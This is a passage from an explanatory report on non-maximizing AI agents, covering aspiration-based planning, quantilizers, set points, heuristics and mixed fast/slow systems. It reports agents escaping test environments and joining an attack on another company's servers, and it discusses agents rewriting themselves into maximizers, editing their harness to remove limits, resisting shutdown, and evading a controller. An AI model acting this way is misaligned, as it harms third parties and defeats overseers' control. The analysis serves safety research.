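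The project's algorithm therefore looks for moderate actions at every step. Before it starts, the agent calculates feasibility intervals, which are the ranges between the lowest and highest totals it could still expect from each situation and after each action. It then gives each action its own target, which is the current target if the action's interval contains it and the nearest end of the interval if not. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, and chooses between them with the formula above. Once it sees what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new situation's interval.

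The post illustrates this with a household robot that shops for apples. At the market it can buy three apples or six.

| Action | Chance of reaching the market | Apples it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Take public transport | 2/3 | 2 to 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the robot considers taking public transport, whose interval of 2 to 4 contains the target. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this on average by buying six apples with probability 0.25 and three otherwise. Two-thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the overall average equals the original target.

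If the robot had instead considered walking and staying at home, it would have walked with probability 5/6 and bought three apples. The average is the same, but the robot would end up with no apples one time in six instead of one in three. The basic algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two, so a designer who cares about the difference has to add another criterion.

The post proves that the expected total equals the target whenever the target is feasible at the start and the world model is correct. But to achieve this, the agent has to calculate the highest and lowest totals it could reach. That takes at least as much planning as maximizing, so the agent doesn't get the shorter search that Simon's rule allows.

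### Meeting several targets at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities. The user describes a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten apples or oranges in any mixture for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so it needs no exchange rate between them. Instead, the user builds any trade-offs into the set. The set must contain every weighted average of any two combinations in it, so a user who wants either no chairs or ten, but not five, can't express this as a set of acceptable numbers of chairs.

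The agent also has to determine which average results it can achieve. For two quantities, these results form a flat shape that may have too many corners to work with easily. Dima and colleagues replace it with a triangle inside it, where each corner is the average result of one reference policy. The agent can achieve any point in the triangle by mixing the three policies, because every point is a weighted average of the corners. For three quantities, the replacement is a solid with four corners, and for *d* quantities it is a shape with *d* + 1 corners, called a simplex.

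Suppose an agent controls a greenhouse and has these three reference policies:

| Reference policy | Average temperature | Average humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off | 16°C | 40% |
| Heater on | 28°C | 40% |
| Humidifier on | 16°C | 70% |

If the target is 20°C and 50 per cent humidity, the agent can meet it on average by following each of the three policies with probability one-third. Picking one policy for the whole season would cause another version of the ice-age problem, so this algorithm also decides step by step.

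At each step, the agent first picks any action. It then picks other actions that can pull the average back towards each corner of the simplex, and works out the highest probability it can give its first choice while keeping the average acceptable. In the greenhouse, if its first choice is the heater, it gives the other actions enough probability to keep the average temperature from rising too far. The agent can also narrow its set of acceptable results as it goes, which gives it more freedom in the current step but less in later ones.

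Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall within the user's set if the set overlaps the simplex at the start. The proof assumes a correct world model and a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can return to. A designer can meet the last condition by counting the time as part of the situation, so that the same room an hour later is a different situation.

The work of preparing for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. After that, the work at each step is proportional to the number of available actions and doesn't depend on the number of situations. If the user's set is a simplex, the work grows at most with the fourth power of the number of quantities, so going from three quantities to six could multiply it by 16. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but simulations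 in random environments suggest that the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

These requirements are low for a planning method, but the number of situations can be enormous. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible situations, and a codebase has far more such facts. A coding agent could use the method only with a much simplified model of its task, and the guarantee would depend on how accurately that model represents the task.

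### Choosing among adequate actions

A target is usually easier to reach than a maximum, so the agent often has many adequate actions to choose from. SatisfIA's researchers want the agent to choose safer actions from among these. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, such as favouring actions whose results vary little, or staying close to a default policy learned from people doing similar work.

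They also propose a criterion called disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given situation, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. If the agent could bring about 1,000 futures after one action and only ten after another, it would tend to choose the second. The measure is attractive because it needs no list of human values, but it rates a rearranged bookshelf as no less disorderly than a collapsed bridge.

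Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since the agent would then be a maximizer again. They suggest that the agent choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for safer ones. Their experiments measure how hard it is to find reference policies, not whether the safety criteria make an agent safer.

### Learning to hit a target

Before turning to planning, the project tried to build such agents with Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. An ordinary Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In the first variant, the agent aimed for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, so 0 meant minimizing and 1 meant maximizing.

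This worked as expected in a bandit problem, where the average reward rose in proportion to λ. The average total is less predictable when actions affect later situations. In one small example it is 20λ², so setting λ to one-half gives 5 instead of 10, which is half of the possible 20. A designer who wants a total of 10 can't tell in advance which λ to choose.

Another variant starts with a target for the whole task and subtracts each reward as it arrives. The agent can overshoot the target if an early reward is unusually large. Suppose the target is 10 and the first reward is 15 half the time. When that happens, the remaining target is −5, which the agent has no way to reach. If its total is 15 in those cases and exactly 10 in the rest, its average is 12.5.

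Rescaling the target to what is still feasible should fix this, as it does in the planning algorithm, but in the experiments it was less stable than simple subtraction. The agent underestimated how much reward it could get later, so it collected too much early in each run and then had to avoid reward towards the end. Training the upper and lower estimates separately made rescaling perform as well as subtraction in the bandit problem and a small boat-racing game, but only after a million steps. Rescaling still did badly at finding the exit of an empty grid.

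An agent with a target needs accurate estimates of what its actions are worth, while a maximizer only needs its estimates to rank the best action first. Suppose the agent from the first example estimates its two actions at 5 and 1, but they are actually worth 10 and 2. A maximizer would still take the better action. An agent with a target of 4 would take it with probability (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, and its actual average would be 8, twice the target.

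In a version of their paper corrected in February 2025, Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning is viable. A learned version for language-model agents would still need to estimate each action's results accurately, which may be hard for a task the agent has never seen.

### Set points

Animals regulate many quantities for which too much is as bad as too little, such as body temperature and blood sugar. The desired level is a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use set points to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They define drive as the distance between the body's current state and its set points, and reward as a reduction in drive:

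drive = (sum over all variables of |set point − current level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

reward = drive before − drive after

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive grows with distance. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its distance from the set point. The same meal, which raises an animal's energy by two units, then has very different values:

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Reward |
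|---|---|---|
| 3 below the set point | 1 below | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 2 below | at the set point | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 1 below | 1 above | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| At the set point | 2 above | 0 − 4 = −4 |

The formula also balances several needs. If the animal in the first row is also three units short of water, the meal is worth only 3.7 instead of 8, because most of the drive that remains after the meal comes from thirst. The language models in BioBlue failed mainly at this sort of balancing.

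An agent with set points is still a maximizer. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing total reward is the same as minimizing total deviation from the set points, as long as the agent weights later rewards less. Without this discounting, the agent would have no reason to hurry. An animal whose drive falls from 9 to 0 earns a total reward of 9 whether it eats now or after ten steps of hunger. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, eating now is worth 9 and eating later only 3.1. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* changes what the agent maximizes and gives it a level above which more of a good thing is harmful.

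Goodhart's law also applies to set points. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates a meal's benefit from its taste because it can't wait for digestion to find out. Very tasty food can make this estimate too high, so the animal eats past its set point. An AI agent with a faulty sensor could overshoot its target for the same reason.

Real hunger may not work quite like this. *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback* describes hunger as a form of feedback control, but questions whether the brain literally computes an error signal by comparing a set point with the current state. Engineers can use the formula even if animals don't. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, applies it to artificial agents that learn to maximize the resulting rewards over time.

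In October 2026 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested that AI developers should learn from drives like hunger. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) starts with an incident that July, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their separate environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another urged it on.

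Zador says that the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care. By his definition, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if that fact changes what it does. Zhang and colleagues found a milder gap between knowing and caring in agents that judged a search tool useless but kept using it. Zador argues that in animals, a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI safety researchers could learn from this.

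*Artificial Id* (2026) sketches an architecture along these lines. An id component influences what the agent keeps pursuing, and an ego component turns that influence into reasoning and action. Both operate within hard constraints and limits on the agent's authority. The paper doesn't test the combined system, and it acknowledges that the signals feeding the id's drives must correspond to what benefits the user.

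Hunger is a lasting drive, but it fades once the animal has eaten enough. An engineer could copy either feature without the other, and an agent with a lasting drive that never faded would be harder to stop. The choice of drive also matters. A robot with a built-in drive to keep its battery charged might resist being switched off, so it would be safer for the robot to recharge only when its task requires it.

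### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes without setting a target for the result. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in 2015. It needs a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people take when they do the same job. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction *q*. In that example, it imitates people when *q* is 1, and as *q* gets smaller, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

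Restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. This gives a limit on harm:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the trusted distribution / *q*

If people doing the job cause a disaster once in 10,000 times and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the score. The earlier example, with one harmful plan at the top of a list of 10,000 equally likely ones, is the worst case:

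| Fraction *q* | Plans it chooses from | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% |

With *q* at 0.01, the quantilizer always picks a plan that scores in the top 1 per cent, and it avoids the harmful one 99 per cent of the time. *explained simply quantilizers* describes this as trading some capability for safety, where the user sets *q* according to their tolerance for risk. The trade is good when some fairly common actions in the trusted distribution do much better than average. If good actions are extremely rare, *q* has to be so small that the limit on harm offers little protection.

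A risk of one in 100 is also high for anything the agent does often. If it makes 100 independent decisions at that risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. Splitting a task into steps can raise the risk further, because the increases in likelihood at each step multiply. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of four steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10,000 times (10 × 10 × 10 × 10) as likely as it was among people. To keep the original limit, the designer would have to apply *q* to whole plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

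Simon's rule can produce the same behaviour as a quantilizer. Suppose an agent draws plans at random from a trusted distribution and takes the first that meets its standard. If one plan in 100 meets it, each of those plans becomes 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was under that distribution, just as with *q* = 0.01. The agent also examines 100 plans on average, so its risk can grow by a factor equal to the average number of plans it examines.

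A very high standard is therefore risky as well as slow. If the only plan that meets the standard exploits a flaw in the score, the agent will keep searching until it finds that plan. The limit on harm also depends on drawing every plan from the same trusted distribution. A language model could supply that distribution if the plans it ordinarily drafts are safe, but an agent that changes its approach after each failure is no longer drawing from it.

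### Ways back to maximizing

An agent that starts with a modest goal might still end up maximizing. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a satisficer able to improve itself could easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximizer. Suppose it needs at least a 90 per cent chance of finishing a task. Doing the work directly gives it a 92 per cent chance, and rewriting itself as a maximizer gives it 99. Both options are good enough, so its goal allows it to become a maximizer, although its designers would object.

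Simon's satisficer might not rewrite itself even if doing so would be acceptable, because it stops at the first satisfactory option and, for most tasks, will probably think of doing the work first. Armstrong's argument is stronger when the standard is so high that no ordinary plan meets it. If the task required a 98 per cent chance of success, only the rewritten agent would qualify.

SatisfIA's researchers responded to the argument by having the agent aim for an exact value or a range. An agent with a target of 4 has no reason to maximize that value, because it would overshoot. But it could still maximize something else, such as how close it gets to 4. It could also reach an exact target through extreme actions, since an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect can average out to the right temperature. The rule for choosing each step therefore has to exclude extreme actions.

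In the planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that starts with only a minimum, like a satisficer, may acquire an upper limit as its set of acceptable results shrinks. It therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. This protection lasts only while the decision algorithm stays unchanged, and an agent that can edit its own code or harness could remove it.

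A modest target can also lead to endless checking. Suppose an agent has to produce exactly 100 parts and has counted them once. It might have miscounted, so it could count again, then build a better counting machine, then guard the machine against interference. If each check cuts the chance of error by 90 per cent, an initial 10 per cent chance falls to 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent. It never reaches zero, so the agent always has a reason to check again, even though the number of parts is fixed.

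This agent maximizes the probability that it has met its target. Setting a threshold for that probability solves the problem in principle. With a threshold of 98 per cent, the agent stops after the first check. The method of Dima and colleagues can express such goals, for example at least a 95 per cent chance of success and at most a 1 per cent chance of damage. The agent still has to rely on its estimate of the probability, and with a threshold of 99.9999 per cent it would still do most of the checking.

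Set-point agents are more exposed to this problem because any deviation from the set point reduces their reward. An agent that must keep a room at exactly 20°C could always gain a little by securing the power supply against ever less likely failures. Allowing any temperature between 19 and 21°C without penalty removes the incentive to correct small deviations, but the agent still has an incentive to prevent large ones unless the designer also sets an acceptable risk or penalizes the agent for effort.

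Finally, an agent can keep its own decision rule but delegate the task to a system that maximizes. For example, an agent asked to sell surplus stock for at least $10,000 might use a trading program that maximizes revenue. The sale would meet the target, but the program might mislead buyers to get a higher price. SatisfIA's researchers recognize this problem and have set it aside for now. It matters in practice for language-model agents because they routinely call other programs and models.

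An upper limit on revenue would make that trading program a poor choice, and a harness could block access to it. Forbidding all optimizers would be too strict, since an agent that plans a delivery route may have good reason to use one. With a quantilizer, the risk depends on how often people doing the same job hand it to an unsupervised maximizer. The quantilizer will do so at most 1/*q* times as often as they do.

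## Heuristics and systems with several ways of deciding

An agent may stop because its result is good enough or because further improvement isn't worth the effort. Research on heuristics suggests another possible reason to stop. Beyond some point, more information can make a decision worse, even when getting it takes no effort.

Simon's house seller searches for options. Many heuristics are instead for someone who already has the options and needs facts to choose between them, such as a doctor who must classify a patient as high or low risk. That person has to decide when to stop gathering facts.

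### One good reason

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a heuristic called take-the-best, which decides between two options on a single fact. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each option, and it has three parts:

1. Search rule: look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the most reliable.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that is "yes" for one option and "no" for the other.
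3. Decision rule: choose the option with the "yes".

A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which it pointed to the right option, counting only pairs where the two options differed on that cue. Suppose a coding agent has to guess which of two files contains a bug. If exactly one of the two files had recently changed in each of 50 earlier pairs, and that file contained the bug in 40 of them, the cue "recently changed" has a validity of 0.8.

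| Cue | Validity | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the error message | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Recently changed | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Has no tests | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Over 500 lines long | 0.60 | no | yes |

The error message names both files, so the agent moves on to the next cue. Only file A has recently changed, so the agent stops and opens file A without checking the tests or the length. Another heuristic, tallying, counts every cue equally, which favors file B by three to two.

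If the cues are independent and the files were equally likely to contain the bug at the start, the agent can check the answer by multiplying odds. The recent change favours A by 4 to 1. The missing tests and the length together favour B by 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5 to 1. File A is therefore slightly more likely, and take-the-best picks it after two cues. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports a proof that take-the-best is optimal when the cues are independent and each one outweighs all the later ones combined. If the validity of "has no tests" were 0.75, the missing tests and the length would together favour B by 4.5 to 1, and take-the-best would open the less likely file first.

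A designer can change one part of the heuristic and keep the rest. For example, an agent that doesn't know which cues are reliable could keep checking cues until two point to the same option, which works well if checking a cue takes few resources. With the cues in the order shown, an agent using this rule would choose file B.

Fast-and-frugal trees apply the same idea to sorting cases into categories. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes one for heart attack patients. If a patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the doctor classifies the patient as high risk and asks nothing more. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is classified as low risk. For older patients, the classification depends on whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree needs at most three answers, and it was more accurate than some complex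 statistical methods that used many more measurements. A harness could use a similar tree to decide whether an agent may delete a file, with "ask the user" as one outcome.

### Why ignoring information can help

A rule learned from a sample can be wrong on average, or it can change too much from one sample to the next. Statisticians call the first problem bias and the second variance, and they add the two together:

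total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose an agent wants to estimate how often a new tool works, and the true rate is 60 per cent. The obvious method is to try the tool a few times and use the share of successes. This estimate has no bias, but with four trials its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. Always guessing 50 per cent has no variance and a squared bias of 0.01, so its expected squared error is one-sixth as large. The two methods are equally accurate at 24 trials, and beyond that the agent should use the data. If the tool worked 90 per cent of the time, the fixed guess would have a squared bias of 0.16 and would be less accurate than an estimate from even one trial.

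The fixed guess, like more useful rules, does well only if it is roughly right and data are scarce. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More complex curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days, because the complex curves had also fitted the sample's random variation.

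Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, and with a small sample many of those weights are poor. Tallying avoids this problem by not estimating weights. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues and ignores how they overlap. Minimalist is a version of take-the-best that looks at the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report how these methods compared on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two cities is larger.

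| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on data it had learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was best on the data it was fitted to, but take-the-best did better on new data. It was only three points more accurate there, but it used less than a third of the cues, so it saved effort without losing accuracy. Checking the cues in random order lowered accuracy by six points.

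Later tests on the city question compared take-the-best with a small neural network and several other learning methods. In the first test, take-the-best matched or beat them all when it learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but lost when it learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that this test scored the methods partly on cities they had already seen. When Brighton scored them only on new cities, take-the-best won at every sample size.

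The advantage of simple heuristics tends to disappear when there is plenty of data or little noise, because a flexible method can then estimate the weights well. It also depends on how the cues are related. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best, which ignores the overlap between cues, with a version that takes it into account. Take-the-best worked better in an artificial environment where the cues were closely related, but worse in one where they were unrelated, even though it had no bias there.

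A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so for general questions it is far from the conditions that favour simple rules. But it may have little data on a particular user's habits or a company's unusual codebase, where a simple rule might do better than an elaborate guess. The argument doesn't show that an agent should stop reading search results early, because bias and variance concern how a rule is learned from examples. An extra document can still be misleading for other reasons.

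### What an agent would need

To use take-the-best, an agent needs cues in a sensible order. It could get that order from a person or from what the model already knows, but it needs feedback to check it. Feedback is easy to get when the agent opens a file and finds the bug, but much harder for a report that nobody reads closely.

An agent needs some practice to learn which cues are most reliable. If two cues have validities of 0.8 and 0.7 and the agent has seen each tested on 25 pairs, it will rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. An agent using take-the-best also never looks at the cues after the one that settled the choice, so it would have to check them occasionally to find out whether they had become more reliable.

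Finally, the agent has to recognize which environment it is in. A cue such as "recently changed" may work very well in a codebase that changes once a month but be useless if every file changes daily.

*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a simulated household assistant that has to work out which object a person means by a vague request such as "put a fruit on the table". The assistant first uses logical rules to remove impossible choices, such as an orange that is already on the table. It then scores each remaining object on how well it fits what just happened, how well it matches the user's habits and how recently it came up, and adds the scores in a weighted form of tallying.

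In one example, the user has just had a book put on the table, and the assistant hears only "Could you switch on" before the sound cuts out. The weights are 0.40 for fit, 0.45 for habits and 0.15 for recent use.

| Object | Fit | Habits | Recent use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Television | 0.300 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Microwave | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.19 |

The assistant acts if the best total is at least 25 per cent higher than the next one, and otherwise it asks. The lamp's total is 75 per cent higher, so the assistant switches the lamp on. The assistant scores every object and picks the one with the highest total, using the threshold only to decide whether to act or ask, so it isn't satisficing.

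Fu and Sridharan tested the assistant on 3,000 vague commands, based on routines that five people had described. When it had to choose without asking the user, it picked the right object 62.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that stronger ones have since replaced, was right 30.9 per cent of the time with the same history of each user. That rose to 35.9 per cent when the logical rules had first removed the impossible choices. When asking was allowed, the assistant asked for clarification on 27 per cent of the commands and GPT-5.1 on 46 per cent. The assistant was still right more often on the remaining commands.

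The simple scoring rule doesn't explain most of the assistant's success. A version that used the same rule but recorded habits by object category scored only 25.7 per cent, which is worse than GPT-5.1. The full assistant describes objects by properties they share, so it can apply some of what it learns from a habit involving peaches to apricots. It also records sequences, such as switching on a light after handling something to read. A heuristic depends heavily on the quality of its cues, and most of the work on this assistant went into them.

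The assistant also fails badly if it misjudges its environment. When Fu and Sridharan gave it another user's history, its accuracy fell to 16.0 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent when it had no history.

### Fast and slow solvers

An agent that works in several environments may need several procedures and a way to switch between them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A fast solver answers from past experience, and a slow solver reasons through the problem. A metacognitive controller, so called because it monitors the other parts, decides which solver's answer to use.

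The fast solver always runs first and returns an answer with a confidence level. The controller accepts the answer if there is no time to do more, or if it seems good enough given that confidence, the solver's past record and a quality threshold. Otherwise, the controller calls the slow solver if the task requires a fully correct answer. If a partly correct answer would do, it calls the slow solver only when the expected improvement is worth the extra time. The controller therefore combines an aspiration level with a stopping rule that weighs expected improvement against time.

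In one experiment, SOFAI had to find its way across a grid to an unknown goal, with penalties for breaking unknown rules. The table gives averages over ten grids, with 500 attempts on each.

| System | Penalty | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | 622 | 21.6 | 26 |
| Slow solver only | 208 | 11.5 | 236 |
| SOFAI | 156 | 16.3 | 100 |

The article says SOFAI did better than either solver alone on route length, time and penalties, but its figures support this only for penalties. The slow solver found shorter routes, and the fast one took less time. SOFAI is a good compromise for someone who cares about all three. It also came to rely more on the fast solver as it gained experience. After every 25 attempts, the controller worked out what the slow solver would have done on some recent ones and adjusted how readily it called that solver.

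The other experiment used planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. The fast solver was a small language model trained on plans, and the slow solver was a conventional planning program, either FastDownward or LPG. A plan is optimal if no shorter one would work.

| System | Average time | Correct plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 2.2 s | 70.8% | 68.0% |
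| FastDownward only | 17.1 s | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.7 s | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| LPG only | 0.7 s | 100% | 45.5% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76.2% |

The combination helps because the solvers fail on different problems. On the block problems, the language model solved 68 per cent and FastDownward 51 per cent within the time limit, while SOFAI, which combined them, solved 83 per cent. SOFAI's only advantage over LPG was shorter plans, since LPG solved every problem on its own, and faster.

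The fixed order is a weakness, because SOFAI has to wait for the language model first, even when the model, meant to be the fast option, is slower. In four of the six kinds of problem, FastDownward alone solved every case in about a tenth of a second, while SOFAI took about two seconds. Checking the results was also unusually easy, since the controller could simulate each plan and count how many goals it met, which isn't possible for a task such as writing a summary.

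### Choosing a procedure

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that this controlling layer is what current AI systems lack most. They say that people handle problems too messy for exact calculation with a collection of strategies, including heuristics, stories about how events may unfold, and formal methods such as risk scores. These strategies often conflict, so a wise person also needs ways to gather the information a strategy requires, settle the conflicts and check that the result makes sense.

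Johnson and colleagues want AI systems to choose well between ways of deciding, such as trusting their own judgment or trusting someone better informed. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist faces this choice when she consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Ordinary training scores only the answer, so a model can learn to imitate a wise person's answers without learning when to use each method. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model to state its strategy along with its answer and rewarding it only if both are right. Their article is an argument and includes no experiments.

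Choosing a procedure is itself a decision, which can lead to a regress of deciding how to decide. SOFAI avoids the regress by giving the controller a fixed rule, but that rule still has to choose well enough to justify having several procedures. Suppose an agent has two procedures, each of which succeeds on 90 per cent of the tasks that suit it and 60 per cent of the others. If 80 per cent of tasks suit procedure A, an agent that always uses A succeeds 84 per cent of the time. An agent that tries to match the procedure to the task does better only if it chooses correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. If it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds on 87 per cent of tasks, a gain of only three points before counting the effort of choosing.

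A person's memory can narrow the choice of heuristics without any deliberation. Gigerenzer and Brighton discuss a heuristic that predicts the winner of a tennis match by picking the player whose name is familiar. It predicted matches at Wimbledon in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did, but it works only for someone who has heard of one player and not the other. An agent's harness could narrow the choice in a similar way, for example by using a rule based on a user's habits only when it has a history for that user. Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that nobody fully understands how people select among the heuristics that remain.

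### Different agents, different flaws

Variety can also exist across many agents, where it may limit the damage from a flawed score. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that a changing population of agents with different measures is the best protection against Goodhart's law. Hunger, thirst and the desire to mate are each a poor guide to an animal's evolutionary success, but together they are a fairly good one, as long as none of them takes over, as happens in addiction.

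Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also describe a population of programs that evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. If they all play rock, a program that always plays paper will take over, then one that always plays scissors, and the population cycles without improving. In a varied population, no such simple strategy beats everyone. They conclude that people should be cautious about concentrating AI in one place, and that AI systems should differ in their objectives and in how they work. Their evidence is mostly analogies from biology and human groups, and they report no tests with AI agents that do practical work.

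The best-known formal argument for variety comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated searchers on a ring of positions and gave each position a random value. One searcher might look 1, 5 and 9 places ahead, and another 2, 5 and 11. Each searcher moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. A group continued until no member could improve on the best position found so far. Groups of randomly chosen searchers usually did better than groups of the individually best ones, because the best searchers tended to use similar steps and so stopped at the same positions.

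Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in 2014 as having little content. The theorem assumes that for every position short of the best, some searcher in the pool can find an improvement, so a large enough random group will always reach the best position. The group of "best" searchers consists of copies of a single searcher, so it is unsurprising that it loses. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, criticized the simulation because a searcher's success on one random ring does little to predict its success on another. When they made neighbouring values more alike, so that skill carried over between rings, groups of the best searchers could win.

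Even if the result holds, it doesn't support the claim about flawed scores. Hong and Page's searchers all see the same correct values. If the score had a flaw, a group with varied ways of searching would be more likely to find the option that exploits it. To protect against a flawed score, the agents need different scores or standards, and something has to compare their results, or each agent can exploit its own measure unchecked. For example, an agent that reduces complaints by hiding the complaint form will look good by its own measure, but an agent that monitors repeat purchases might notice that customers are leaving.

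### Many decisions from one model

Variety is lost when many organizations rely on the same model. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied employers who hire from the same group of applicants and can rank them either independently or with a shared, more accurate algorithm. They showed that if every employer uses the algorithm, the average quality of the people hired can fall, even though each employer seems to gain by using it. If the shared ranking wrongly puts a weak applicant in second place, the second employer to choose will hire that person. With separate rankings, the second employer judges the applicants afresh and may avoid the mistake.

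Shared errors also affect the same people. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten. If they all use the same model in the same way, one suitable applicant in ten gets no offers. If their errors are independent, almost no suitable applicant is rejected by all ten. Real employers would be somewhere in between.

Variety has a drawback when agents can do serious harm. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of having a flaw that makes it delete a customer's data. Ten copies of one agent share their flaws, so the chance that at least one deletes data is still 1 per cent, though in that case all ten do. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one deletes data rises to 9.6 per cent, though all ten will almost never fail together. Variety therefore helps when the other agents can correct or outvote the one that fails, but it makes matters worse when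 a single failure is already a disaster.

### Procedures, opinions and personas

A developer can make copies of a language model give more varied answers by telling one to act as a cautious lawyer and another as an ambitious engineer. These roles may bring out different considerations, but they don't necessarily change how the copies search or when they stop.

Much of the evidence for variety in human groups also concerns opinions rather than procedures. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues cite studies in which too much communication made groups less diverse and less successful, while groups did better if people first worked alone and then combined their solutions. One reason variety helps is that independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging ten independent estimates removes 90 per cent of the variance. Copies of one model may well make correlated errors, and if the correlation is 0.5, averaging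 ten estimates removes only 45 per cent.

Averaging doesn't remove a shared error. If every copy tends to keep searching after the search has failed, asking ten of them whether to continue will give the same wrong answer ten times. Different models can share this tendency too. In the experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, most of the agents kept using a broken search tool, although they came from several developers. The evidence on varied opinions therefore applies to stopping only if the personas or models stop at different points.

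### Predicting and auditing a mixed system

A simple procedure can be easy to inspect on its own. Fu and Sridharan's assistant can print the scores behind every choice, so an engineer can see why it made each one. Mixing procedures makes a system harder to predict, because its behaviour also depends on which procedure it uses.

Suppose a slow procedure breaks a safety rule on 0.1 per cent of tasks and a fast one on 2 per cent. If the controller sends 10 per cent of tasks to the fast procedure, the system breaks the rule on 0.29 per cent of tasks. If it later sends 90 per cent, the rate rises to 1.81 per cent, although neither procedure has changed. SOFAI shifted towards its fast solver as it gained experience, so test results for a new system might no longer hold a month later. An attacker could also make a dangerous task look routine so that the controller would choose the less careful procedure.

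An auditor would have to test each procedure separately, then test how the controller chooses between them. A company that runs ten different agents has to look for flaws in each one, and can't fix them all with a single update as it could with ten copies of the same agent. These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the procedures fail on clearly different tasks, as SOFAI's solvers did on the block problems. The developer can reduce them by recording which procedure made each decision, retesting the system whenever the controller changes, and having the harness apply the same permission limits to every procedure.

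## How to test whether a system satisfices

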